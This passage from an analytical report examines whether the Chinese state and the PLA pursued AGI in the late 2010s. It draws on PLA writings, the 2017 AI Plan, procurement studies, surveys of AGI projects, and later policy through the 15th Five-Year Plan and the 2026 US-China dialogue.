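The "singularity" in the title of Kania's report is a term some PLA thinkers used for a time when combat moves too fast for people to make each decision. In writing about AGI, the word usually refers to a time when machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. In such combat, humans would supervise machines that act without waiting for approval. Fast, specialised programs could make this possible without general intelligence, and some air and missile defences already worked largely in this way.

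The most extreme statement came from an arms company. Gregory Allen, who made four trips to China in 2018 to attend conferences and meet officials, reported it in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). At a defence forum in Beijing that October, Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third-largest defence company, said that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. He predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025, and that an "AI cluster" might take over from people in the command structure. He didn't explain how, and his company had weapons to sell. (He is not the Zeng Yi who studies brain-inspired AI and ran the survey on strong AI. Anyone searching for the name together with "AGI" could easily attribute the scientist's interests to the arms company.)

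Kania describes senior PLA officers who distrusted their subordinates and used modern communications to give orders directly to units several levels below them. Such officers might prefer software to junior commanders, but they might be just as unwilling to hand authority to a machine. The Party's control of the army made handing over that authority even harder. In 2017 Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party, and a general AI system with access to weapons would have been a much more serious political risk.

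American plans also shaped what the PLA wanted. Its researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy of the period based on autonomous systems and teams of people and machines, and Kania found that the uses they listed for AI were fairly similar to the American ones. They hoped to overtake the United States, but not necessarily with more intelligent machines. Allen gives the example of cheap, long-range unmanned submarines that could threaten American aircraft carriers. Such a submarine needs good navigation and long endurance, but not general intelligence.

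### What the 2017 Plan asked civilian researchers to do

The 2017 Plan has a short section on military-civil fusion in AI. In it, the State Council told research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry to set up regular channels for communication and coordination. It encouraged strong civilian research teams to take on major defence projects in AI and wanted all kinds of AI technology to move quickly into defence. It also wanted technology from defence laboratories to be used in civilian products.

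The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan lists command and decision-making, 军事推演, and defence equipment as military uses of AI. The list does not include AGI. The Chinese term seems to mean war-gaming, simulation and similar planning work, according to a report by Kania, who helped translate the plan for DigiChina. DigiChina's translation, "military deduction", could be misread as a machine that reasons about war. All three uses were already among the PLA's main interests.

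One instruction in the plan does matter for AGI. In the Chinese text, the State Council says that research on the basic theory of AI should be organised with military and civilian sharing in mind (以军民共享共用为导向), but DigiChina's English translation leaves out the sharing. "Basic theory" is also the title of Box 1, which contains the plan's only possible reference to AGI and its topics in brain-inspired computing. The State Council also ordered that all the new research platforms, including a planned AI supercomputing centre, be open to military users under the relevant rules.

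So the State Council intended the PLA to have access to whatever civilian scientists learned about general AI, just as it did for every other topic in the box.

The PLA also helped carry out the plan. According to Kania, the responsible bodies included Liu Guozhi's commission, the PLA's Equipment Development Department and the office of a Party commission on military-civil fusion that Xi Jinping had led since early 2017. In August 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology and Liu's commission issued a joint plan for military-civil fusion in science. A general could have asked these bodies to include AGI in the megaproject, but the published 2018 call for proposals included no such task.

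### What the PLA bought

Fedasiuk and colleagues, at CSET, collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. They searched 18,354 public equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to armed drones, for 14 keywords such as "intelligent", "unmanned", "robot" and "learning". With help from an AI research assistant, they identified 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy, 1.9 per cent of those searched.

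They sorted these into seven uses: autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, training, command and control, and target recognition. General AI was not one of them. The logistics purchases included software for predicting when equipment would need maintenance, which is useful to any organisation with a lot of vehicles.

In its summary of the study, CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military. That would be less than 1 per cent of China's $209 billion official defence budget for 2021. The estimate is rough. Taking 1.9 per cent of the PLA's likely equipment budget gives about the same figure, but that calculation is reliable only if AI contracts are worth as much on average as other contracts.

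Later studies describe a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, flagged 1,617 AI tenders among more than 850,000 procurement records since 2020. This is about 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the CSET share, but the difference reflects the methods more than the PLA. Datenna used two keywords instead of 14 and did not limit its records to equipment contracts.

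CSET researchers later examined thousands of procurement documents for an article in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, they found many cheap projects with short deadlines and concluded that the PLA was "not waiting for AI breakthroughs". An army counting on AGI would presumably have been waiting for such breakthroughs, at least in part of its budget.

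All these records date from 2020 or later, so they are indirect evidence about 2017. They are still relevant, because a large AGI programme that began in 2018 would probably have been buying things two years later.

### What the tenders leave out

Nearly a quarter of the notices in the 2020 collection were confidential or secret, but the proportion varied widely by type of notice. The shares below are calculated from Fedasiuk and colleagues' counts.

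| Type of notice | Total | Confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 5,620 | 52% |
| Bid solicitations | 10,691 | 30% |
| Contract awards | 21,086 | 12% |
| Inquiries | 12,931 | 5% |

Requirements are notices in which the PLA describes technology it needs and doesn't have. They are the best place to look for an interest in AGI, but more than half were classified. None of the notices in the collection was marked "top secret", the highest level in Chinese secrecy law, so any purchases at that level are missing.

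Keyword searches can also miss relevant contracts. This one would have found a contract with 通用人工智能 (general AI) in its title, because the phrase contains the characters for "artificial intelligence", but not a contract for a "brain-inspired computing chip" (类脑计算芯片), which contains none of the 14 keywords. It would also have missed an order for ordinary servers, which a team training large neural networks would have needed most.

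Tenders also show little about the work an organisation does with its own staff. In early 2018 the National University of Defense Technology set up two research centres in Beijing, one for AI and one for unmanned systems. Each had more than 100 researchers within about a year. According to Allen, the AI centre was known to do basic research on robotics, communication within swarms, wireless networks and cybersecurity, and "likely" did classified work as well.

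A few people at such a centre could have worked on general AI without ever publishing a tender, so the procurement record is almost no evidence against small classified research. It is stronger evidence against a national-scale programme. DeepMind, which was openly trying to build AGI, had around 700 staff at the time and spent over $400 million a year. The PLA could have hidden an effort of that size, but only by classifying or disguising a great many purchases.

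### Military interest in brain-inspired computing

The PLA did take an interest in brain science. In late 2016 a Beijing university and a private company founded an institute for "intelligent equipment" with support from naval, army and missile-force organisations. Kania reports that its subjects were AI, robotics, unmanned systems and "military brain science". She doesn't define the last term, which could include treating head injuries, monitoring tired pilots or controlling machines by brain signals, as well as building computers that work like brains.

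Brain-inspired chips would also be useful to an army that had no interest in AGI or thought that copying a whole mind was impossible. They can process images and sounds with very little electricity, which matters in a small drone or a missile. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operators, so the drone needs to recognise targets and find its way using its onboard computer. Fedasiuk and colleagues expected the PLA to put AI directly into its equipment for this reason. In the 2017 Plan, the State Council also asked for energy-efficient brain-inspired chips and visual sensors.

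The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Engineers call a radio "cognitive" if it can find free frequencies by itself, and "cognitive electronic warfare" means using machine learning to identify and jam enemy signals. A designer at a Chinese missile company spoke of giving cruise missiles a degree of "cognition" and the ability to learn. Such a missile might choose a better route around air defences, but it would not have general intelligence. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that the "intelligentized" weapons China had developed by then built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles.

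None of these studies reports evidence specific enough to show that brain-inspired work was part of an AGI programme, such as a military contract for a system that had to learn many unrelated tasks, or orders for a laboratory to reproduce a whole brain.

### Could the PLA simply use civilian AGI research?

Perhaps the PLA did not need its own AGI programme. If military-civil fusion worked as the State Council intended, any progress towards general AI at a Chinese university or company would also have served the army, whether or not the scientists knew it.

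There is good evidence that little separated civilian from military AI research. Li Deyi, who chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and was affiliated with Tsinghua University, was also a major general who had helped to run the institute behind the PLA's main command platform. The speech-recognition company iFlytek was licensed in 2014 to do business with the PLA. In the summer of 2017 Tsinghua announced plans for a military-civil fusion laboratory to work on AI and other advanced technologies with defence uses. In 2019 another team at the university published the Tianjic chip as a step towards AGI. No published source connects the chip with the laboratory, but a PLA engineer could easily have learned more about it.

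In practice, fusion often worked badly. Kania wrote that the PLA had tended to buy from the state defence industry, that private companies struggled to meet military standards, and that some had little interest in cooperating. Civilian software could also be hard to retrain on military data. In a later paper, *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation* (2018), Kania still saw "considerable challenges" to closer fusion.

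The procurement studies are less clear on this. Most of the 273 AI suppliers that Fedasiuk and colleagues identified in 2020 were private technology companies founded after 2010. But CSET's later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found that 11 of the 15 organisations with the most AI awards were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to defence. Both findings could be right if many private companies win one or two contracts each while the established defence suppliers win dozens. The PLA could evidently buy from the private sector, but it still relied heavily on its established suppliers.

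The PLA could have had access to civilian research without running an AGI programme. Foreign armies could also read the Tianjic paper in *Nature*, but military-civil fusion offered the PLA access to the chip's designers, their software and their future results. That access would have been valuable if Chinese civilian laboratories had been close to AGI in 2019, but at most they could have shared early research. If the PLA's leaders expected to get the results anyway, they had less reason to pay for a secret AGI programme.

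## What outside researchers found when they looked for AGI projects

A few researchers outside China looked for teams working on AGI, rather than starting from government plans, budgets and tenders. Their definitions differed so much that one group counted five Chinese projects and another listed about 30 Chinese organisations.

### A worldwide search for AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum 2017) was the first attempt to list every active AGI project in the world. Baum finished it in November 2017, four months after the State Council issued the 2017 Plan. He searched the web, eight years of the field's specialist journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, 11 earlier technical surveys and two online lists. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, including six based in China. According to a summary by his employer, the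 Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, all six were small, though some belonged to organisations that could have expanded them quickly.

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search with more sources and found 72 projects. To qualify, a team had to be working towards AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, and to have shown some public sign of activity since 2018. The survey included attempts to simulate a whole brain. It included pure deep learning teams only if they said they were trying to build AGI, because deep learning projects as a whole would have far outnumbered the rest.

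American organisations led 32 of the 72 projects and Chinese ones led five.

| Project | Run by | Size | AGI code published | Military link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Research | Baidu | Small-medium | No | Not established |
| Tencent AI Lab | Tencent | Small-medium | No | Not established |
| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Medium | No | Yes |
| China Brain Project | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Small | No | Yes |
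| He4o | Jia Xiaogang, a programmer | Small | Yes | Not established |

"Small" meant roughly five full-time people or fewer, "small-medium" up to 15 and "medium" up to 30, counting only the part of an organisation that worked on AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI were in the top category, with 50 or more.

The drop from six Chinese projects to five came from changes to three entries and is not evidence of a shift in Chinese policy. Baum had listed SingularityNET, an international project, under China, and the later survey moved it to the Netherlands. A Hong Kong company called Real AI no longer appeared active, and the later survey added He4o, which one man had put on the code-sharing site GitHub.

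The two Academy of Sciences projects matter most for judging the Chinese state because they were the only two of the 72 that were entirely within a government. Both also had military links, which Baum had not identified in his 2017 survey. The China Brain Project had a partnership with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and researchers at the brain-inspired centre had written a paper with people from the same academy. These links were thin, but Fitzgerald and colleagues counted any tie to a military. The other seven projects with such ties were all American, and most had research grants from bodies such as DARPA and the US Navy's research office.

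Chinese projects were less open than those elsewhere. Worldwide, 33 of the 72 teams had put AGI code online and five more would share it on request, but He4o was the only Chinese project that had published any. This looks more like ordinary commercial practice than state secrecy, because Baidu and Tencent released other software and companies everywhere tended not to share their AGI code.

China was involved in nine projects, as leader or partner, and the United States was also involved in six of them. Fitzgerald and colleagues took this as a sign of cooperation rather than rivalry. But the three without an American partner were He4o and the two Academy of Sciences projects. The cooperation was among companies and international ventures, so it is poor evidence about the work that the Chinese state ran itself.

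They also found no large government projects, and so concluded that no government seemed to be aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. That is a fair reading of the public record, but they said secret military programmes were beyond the scope of their work.

### A broad search in Chinese

Hannas and colleagues at CSET, working mainly from Chinese sources, asked more broadly who in China was working towards "general AI". By this they meant broadly capable software that could act on its own in unfamiliar situations. They thought it might arrive by an unexpected route, so they looked at mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain and can turn them into actions.

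They described about 30 organisations. An organisation could qualify through its professional standing, achievements, published research or declared intentions, and did not have to say that it wanted general AI. Ten were in mainstream machine learning, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Another ten were in brain-inspired research, and the rest worked on brain-computer interfaces or brain-like chips.

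Part of the case for the second area comes from a companion study, *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021). Hannas and Chang identified 30 institutes whose main work was brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces. These are not the same 30 as in the later list, which includes the technology companies. Of the 561 Chinese papers they also examined, 352 fitted at least one of their categories.

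These categories include planning, imagination and lifelong learning, which a general system would need, but also object and scene recognition, which a security camera needs. The 352 papers show that Chinese scientists were working on many of the same problems as scientists elsewhere, which is all that Hannas and Chang claimed, but not that every paper was part of an attempt to build AGI.

Hannas and Chang cite a survey that is more relevant. It found that 74 per cent of Chinese AI scientists thought brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI, as did 83 per cent of specialists in brain-inspired AI. Many of these researchers therefore probably saw their work as a step towards general AI. But their expectation doesn't show that there was a programme to build it, and specialists have an obvious reason to think well of their own approach.

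Chinese organisations were working in all three areas, and the state supported all three. The CSET analysts describe this as China pursuing general AI by several routes, but it is much less clear that all the organisations were working towards general AI. Hannas and colleagues list the second ten under a heading that calls them "entities pursuing general AI", yet one is a laboratory at Beijing Normal University, opened in 2005, which had recently concentrated on how brains process rewards and store memories. Another, also dating from 2005, studied learning and decision-making in fruit flies and monkeys. This research might one day help someone build a general machine, but it would also make sense in a country with no interest in AGI.

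Hannas and Chang similarly rely on the wording of the 2017 Plan. They describe a top-down programme for a "merger" (混合) of human and artificial intelligence. The Chinese word, the first in 混合增强智能 (hybrid-augmented intelligence), usually just means "mixed" or "hybrid". They also say the plan's aim of a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) brings to mind a country whose AI improves itself until nobody can catch up, though they present this as their own reading. Companies and governments use "first-mover advantage" about any market they hope to enter early.

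Outside researchers have firmer evidence that brain research had support from China's top leadership. In May 2016 Xi Jinping said publicly that connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, was at the forefront of science and would help guide the treatment of brain disease and the development of "intelligent technology". His statement is more specific than anything in Xinhua's report of his 2018 speech on AI, but it still combines medicine and technology, much as the China Brain Project did.

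### One project or forty

Mu-ming Poo's brain research shows how much the number of projects counted depends on the definition. Fitzgerald and colleagues treated the China Brain Project as a single project and considered it small because, in September 2020, they could not find even a website for it. That was reasonable at the time, because the science ministry did not issue the first national call for proposals until a year later.

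Hannas and colleagues counted institutions, including the Academy of Sciences' centre for brain science and intelligence technology, which Poo directs, and the separate brain research centres that opened in Beijing and Shanghai in 2018. Poo advises the Beijing centre and has a large part in the Shanghai one. He also sits on the board of a fourth organisation on their list, a national laboratory in Hefei. The Academy's centre is an umbrella for 39 research institutions in about 15 places. A researcher could therefore defensibly count Poo's network as one AGI project, four, or more than forty.

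Hannas and Chang mention a "brain intelligence" innovation park, set up in 2018 under the Shanghai city government and linked to Poo's centre, with a budget of $1.5 billion. That is about twelve times what the science ministry offered in the first round of the national AI megaproject. If all of it had gone to research, it would be the strongest sign in the record that the state was seriously backing the brain-inspired route. But the figure is an announced budget rather than recorded spending, and it may have included land, buildings and private companies.

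The Tianjic chip's designers at Tsinghua University put "artificial general intelligence" in the title of their paper. Fitzgerald and colleagues still left the chip out of their narrower survey because they classed it as hardware that other people might use for AGI. Hannas and colleagues included the Tsinghua centre that made it. Fitzgerald and colleagues did include Tencent, although its laboratory's website did not mention AGI, because the company had reported that a program for playing a popular video game would bring it closer to AGI.

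The date of each statement also matters when judging the late 2010s. Much of what Hannas and colleagues quote from the big technology companies is from 2021, after large language models had made general AI a fashionable goal. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully at Alibaba and found no AGI project. In June 2021 Alibaba announced a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and said it wanted the model to become the world's leading AGI model. The Hannas and Fitzgerald reports were probably both right when written. Huawei formally began working on general AI in May 2021, though some of its engineers were thinking about AGI in 2017.

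It is possible to combine the two lists and keep only the organisations that had connected their own work with general or human-level AI by the end of 2019. This gives about seven:

- Baidu, which led a national laboratory that in 2017 announced a research platform for general AI
- Tencent
- Horizon Robotics, a Beijing chip company that opened a "General AI Lab" in California in 2018
- the Academy of Sciences' brain-inspired centre
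- the China Brain Project
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Tianjic team at Tsinghua

Seven is a rough count, and a stricter reader would leave out the China Brain Project, whose leader wrote only of "more general" machine intelligence. But it is more useful for this period than five or 30. All seven worked openly, and for at least three of them (Baidu, Tencent and Horizon) general AI was a sideline to a commercial business.

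### What each search was likely to miss

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched only in English, and said they were especially likely to have missed projects that worked in other languages. When they added Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub and readers' suggestions to Baum's sources, they found at least 70 projects that had been active in 2017, compared with Baum's 45. The extra ones were nearly all small. If a few more English-language sources revealed 25 missing projects, a proper search in Chinese would surely have found some too.

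Language was not the only problem. Horizon Robotics advertised in English for researchers, with the words "Our mission is to build artificial general intelligence", yet it is not among the 72 projects, and neither is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

Six of the 72 projects were already active in 2017 but had no public presence until later. Fitzgerald and colleagues reasoned that about six more might be hidden in the same way in 2020. This is a sensible estimate for young companies that haven't launched their websites yet. It doesn't cover a state laboratory, because it is based only on hidden projects that later revealed themselves.

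The CSET studies are far better on Chinese institutions but have the opposite weakness. Their categories are so broad that it is hard to see what would have counted as a negative result. They also have no comparison group, so it is unclear whether thirty organisations is a lot or a few. Hannas and Chang say themselves that this kind of research is not unique to China, and if someone applied the same test to the United States, every large neuroscience department and much of DARPA's work on brain-like chips would probably qualify. The 2020 survey does compare countries, but its Chinese figures are its least reliable.

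Both groups had difficulty allowing for researchers' habit of describing their work in whatever terms will attract support. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 projects that claimed a focus on AGI but showed hardly any work on it, and suspected that some were using the term to get attention. They left these out of the 72. In Chinese science, the word that attracted support was more often "brain". In January 2018 the National Natural Science Foundation gave AI its own funding category, with nine subcategories for AI inspired by neuroscience and cognitive science, so a researcher with a new image-recognition method had good reason to describe it as brain-like.

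The labels can mislead foreign analysts too. The foundation invited proposals for 25 AI projects in August 2017, and Hannas and Chang say that most of them were related to the brain. But only two of the ten approved research areas they list mention the brain. The others include planning, chips, parallel processing and Chinese-language text.

Scientists also linked their work to their leaders' words. After Xi called for research in the "no man's land" of AI, Xu Bo, director of the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, told the science ministry's newspaper that swarm, hybrid and autonomous intelligence had plenty of such unexplored territory. He added that "autonomous evolution" was a bridge from weak AI to general AI. This is the clearest case of a senior scientist connecting Xi's phrase with AGI, but an institute head who worked on those subjects and wanted continued state funding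 might say the same. His remark shows that scientists could read AGI into the speech and say so in an official newspaper, but it does not show that Xi meant AGI.

### Continuous monitoring, and the loss of sources

A list of projects goes out of date quickly. Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 13 had stopped by 2020. Hannas and colleagues instead proposed a "watchboard", a database of Chinese researchers, institutions and publications. Analysts would keep adding to it to follow developments and perhaps forecast some. They built a prototype and argued that the United States had no comparable database for foreign science and technology.

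A watchboard suits the problem well. Nobody knows which line of research will lead to general AI, and there is no agreed way to measure progress towards it, so a change of direction may be more informative than any single count. Analysts who had followed the same few hundred scientists for years could also notice if a group of them stopped publishing, which a one-off survey can't show. But a watchboard finds only work that matches its keywords, and it will raise many false alarms if its categories are as broad as those in the 2021 study.

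Research on Chinese AGI projects depends partly on Chinese sources, which have become harder to access. In the spring of 2023 CNKI, the main commercial database of Chinese academic writing, suspended many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Dissertations are a particular loss, because students often describe a laboratory's projects and funding in more detail than their professors do in journals.

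The CSET studies discussed here came out before the restrictions, so their findings about the late 2010s are not weakened. But the restrictions do make those findings harder for other foreign researchers to check. They also make it harder to tell whether a scientist who disappears from a foreign analyst's searches after 2023 has stopped publishing or is publishing where the analyst can no longer look.

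## Does later AGI policy show that AGI was the aim from the start?

Chinese officials have used the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) far more often since 2020 than around the time of the 2017 Plan. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation thinks they were naming an aim they had held all along. Most other analysts think Beijing wanted useful applications throughout, and took up the language of AGI only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025.

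### What the state did from 2020 to 2026

The first step predated ChatGPT and so was not a response to it. In 2020 Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The city's Party committee and government supported the institute, as did the ministries of science and education. Its task was basic research on "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a person. Here 通用 ("general") clearly refers to more than software with several uses.

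In April 2023, the summary of a Politburo meeting stressed developing 通用人工智能. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, this was the first time China's top leaders had used the term. The *People's Daily* then published an article explaining it. Chan and ChinaTalk's sceptic both cite that article as evidence that the leaders meant "general-purpose AI", a program that can do several jobs. But the passage Chan translates also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it can generalise as people do. That is a good deal closer to AGI than Chan allows, although the article also described the technology as at an early stage.

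Lower officials did not treat the sentence as an order to build a human-level machine. The industry ministry put AGI in the same funding round as the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

In May 2023 Beijing's city government promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" through brain-inspired systems and embodied systems, which learn by acting in the world through a robot or other body. It also promised open training data and applications in medicine, finance and government. Chan thinks the city's measures would read much the same with "AI" in place of "AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and helped run a competition that drew more than 300 teams.

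Xi Jinping held his second Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. He called for advances in basic theory and for hardware and software under Chinese control, but the published account does not mention AGI. The State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions in August. Their main targets were 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the document.

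### How the 2026–2030 plan names AGI

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026 and published it the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan names AGI. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, it encourages work on AI agents, swarm intelligence and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence, as quoted in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, has only 探索 ("explore"), so the translators seem to have added "actively".

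*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter that reviewed all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, describes the wording as cautious. Exploring pathways implies no date and no confidence in any one method. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This claim is hard to reconcile with Johnson's history, because it implies that the 2017 Plan either did not mention AGI or mentioned it only in a way that did not matter.

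In a second passage, which the newsletter does not discuss, the planners use a much stronger verb than "explore". They say, in a box on frontier science, that they will "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The phrase ends an item on brain science, after the treatment of brain diseases. The box's separate item on AI covers chips, software, model design and algorithms but does not mention general intelligence. The planners gave no test or date for the system. Still, this is the best evidence in the later record for some continuity with the 2010s, when the state also placed brain-inspired computing in its brain science project rather than in the AI megaproject.

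The plan also promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Anyone trying to reach AGI by training ever larger models would need such clusters, but a government racing to build AGI would probably have finished the feasibility studies by 2026.

Press summaries can make the plan sound more urgent than it is. MIT FutureTech reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In Euclera's version, the "unconventional measures" are for chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Chips and software would help AI, but that list does not include AI or AGI.

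### One continuous aim, or applications first?

Johnson argues that Beijing never had to choose between AGI and applications, because applications bring in money and political support while frontier research keeps open the possibility of a general intelligence under Chinese control. He is right that the adoption targets in "AI Plus" are no evidence against an interest in AGI, since American companies also sell chatbots while trying to build it.

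He has some support from CSET. Its report *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded institutes were exploring routes to AGI other than large language models, including embodied AI. Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI. Gao also called AI a "commanding height" in competition between great powers.

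Johnson's reading of the documents is much less convincing. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to coordinate "general large models" (通用大模型) with models for particular industries, which Johnson says wrote AGI into national industrial strategy. But because the ministry contrasts these models with industry models, the term most naturally means models that a company can use for many purposes. The English translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article from the Chinese army's newspaper, makes the same objection to Johnson's evidence as a whole.

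Chan has argued the opposite most forcefully. In April 2026 he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). In his newsletter he gave three reasons. Chinese officials are unsure that present methods lead to AGI. They do not believe that the first country to reach AGI wins everything, because Chinese firms have often caught up quickly with foreign inventions. And they see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, whose value depends on how widely people use it.

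The 2017 Plan's economic origins fit Chan's account. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the plan to a broader strategy of upgrading industry and finding new sources of growth. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) likewise found Chinese policymakers far more concerned with spreading AI in the near term than with AGI. But Chan's comparison with electricity may understate how much Beijing expects from AI. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, though she too describes a strategy of self-reliance and diffusion.

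Both sides have to account for the Chinese companies that openly want AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said "Our destination is AGI", and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty and said artificial superintelligence would be the next step. Johnson takes such statements as signs of what the Party-state thinks. Chan finds them puzzling because officials tolerate this language without adopting it. Companies also disagree with one another. Robin Li of Baidu, who proposed the "China Brain" in 2015, has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. ChinaTalk concluded that its sceptic made the stronger case about government policy, and added that the question was flawed because China is not a single actor.

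### Where the two readings make different predictions

The state-backed institute BIGAI shows that a city government and two ministries were willing to pay for AGI research in 2020, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The strict version of the applications-first view, in which officials took up AGI only in response to ChatGPT, is therefore wrong. A milder version could still be true, in which AGI was one research interest among many until ChatGPT made it a subject for national leaders.

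Johnson writes that AGI has "steadily moved" from an implicit objective to an explicit goal. If so, central documents should mention it increasingly often. The table covers the main ones.

| Date | Central document | Mention of 通用人工智能 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The 2017 Plan | Once, in a list of research topics |
| October 2018 | Summary of Xi's first AI session | None |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting summary | Yes |
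| April 2025 | Summary of Xi's second AI session | None |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions | None |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Yes, as something to explore |

Official interest in AGI did not rise steadily. Xi's silence on AGI in 2025 is more significant than his silence in 2018, because by 2025 the Politburo had used the term, DeepSeek had made it a popular subject, and several local governments had plans named after it. If AGI had become a top priority, Xi would have had good reason to say so, though the published summary may have left something out.

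Johnson replies that Xi's 2025 remarks followed the Party's vocabulary of "new generation AI", which Johnson believes has included generalisable intelligence since 2017. This makes his claim almost impossible to test, because if every use of "new generation AI" counts as a reference to AGI, Xi endorses AGI whether or not he mentions it.

The two readings also predict different spending. A state pursuing AGI is likely to concentrate money and computing power and set targets for what its systems can do, while one interested in applications is likely to spread the money around and track how many people use AI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced support worth 1 trillion yuan (about 140 billion dollars) over five years for chips and data, but also for robots, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-flying aircraft. This broad funding, the adoption targets and the small data centres of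 2023 fit the applications-first view much better.

The research topics are harder to interpret. In April 2025 Shanghai's economic commission invited work on AGI in five branches: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The 2017 Plan had included group and brain-inspired intelligence as lines of AI research in their own right. Shanghai may have been stating openly that these lines had always been aimed at AGI, or its officials may have put a fashionable name on work they already supported, as some provinces seem to have done with old industrial plans after 2017. The research continued, but that doesn't show what its sponsors wanted from it in 2017.

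### The American call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The translator of Rong and Hu's article points out that people who talk of such a race assume China is a peer competitor in pursuing AGI.

There was little public evidence for that assumption at the time, mainly the Politburo's sentence from 2023, the local measures and small ministry projects that followed it, and the ambitions of a few companies. DeepSeek had not yet released R1, and neither the "AI Plus" opinions nor the new five-year plan existed.

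In June 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that there was little evidence that China's leadership was directing an AGI effort, and that talk of a race served the interests of Western companies. The Wire China similarly argued that the real race was between American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. A claim can be true even if companies profit from it, so the argument about motives proves little. Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector.

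Someone could defend the recommendation without claiming that China was already racing to build AGI. If AGI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the United States might want it first in case China later decided to pursue it. That argument rests on the value of AGI and doesn't require evidence about China's aims in 2024, let alone 2017.

Later evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) described Chinese leaders pressing AI laboratories to use domestic hardware. A government in a desperate hurry would let them use whatever hardware worked best. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting the most advanced Chinese models, although laboratories reported no official pressure to stop releasing theirs. Chan had named a turn away from open models as a possible sign of a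 race. Export limits could also be a bargaining move, given the long US-China dispute over chips.

### "Super intelligence" in the talks of 2026

The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing show how easily a label can give the impression of an aim. In May, China confirmed a dialogue on "AI governance", according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In September, a few days before Xi met Donald Trump, Xinhua described the preparatory talks as being about "AI related issues", in a report China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

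After the summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China did not adopt the term. Its own statement called the talks an AI dialogue, and its foreign ministry said that it "respects" and "attaches importance" to Trump's term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

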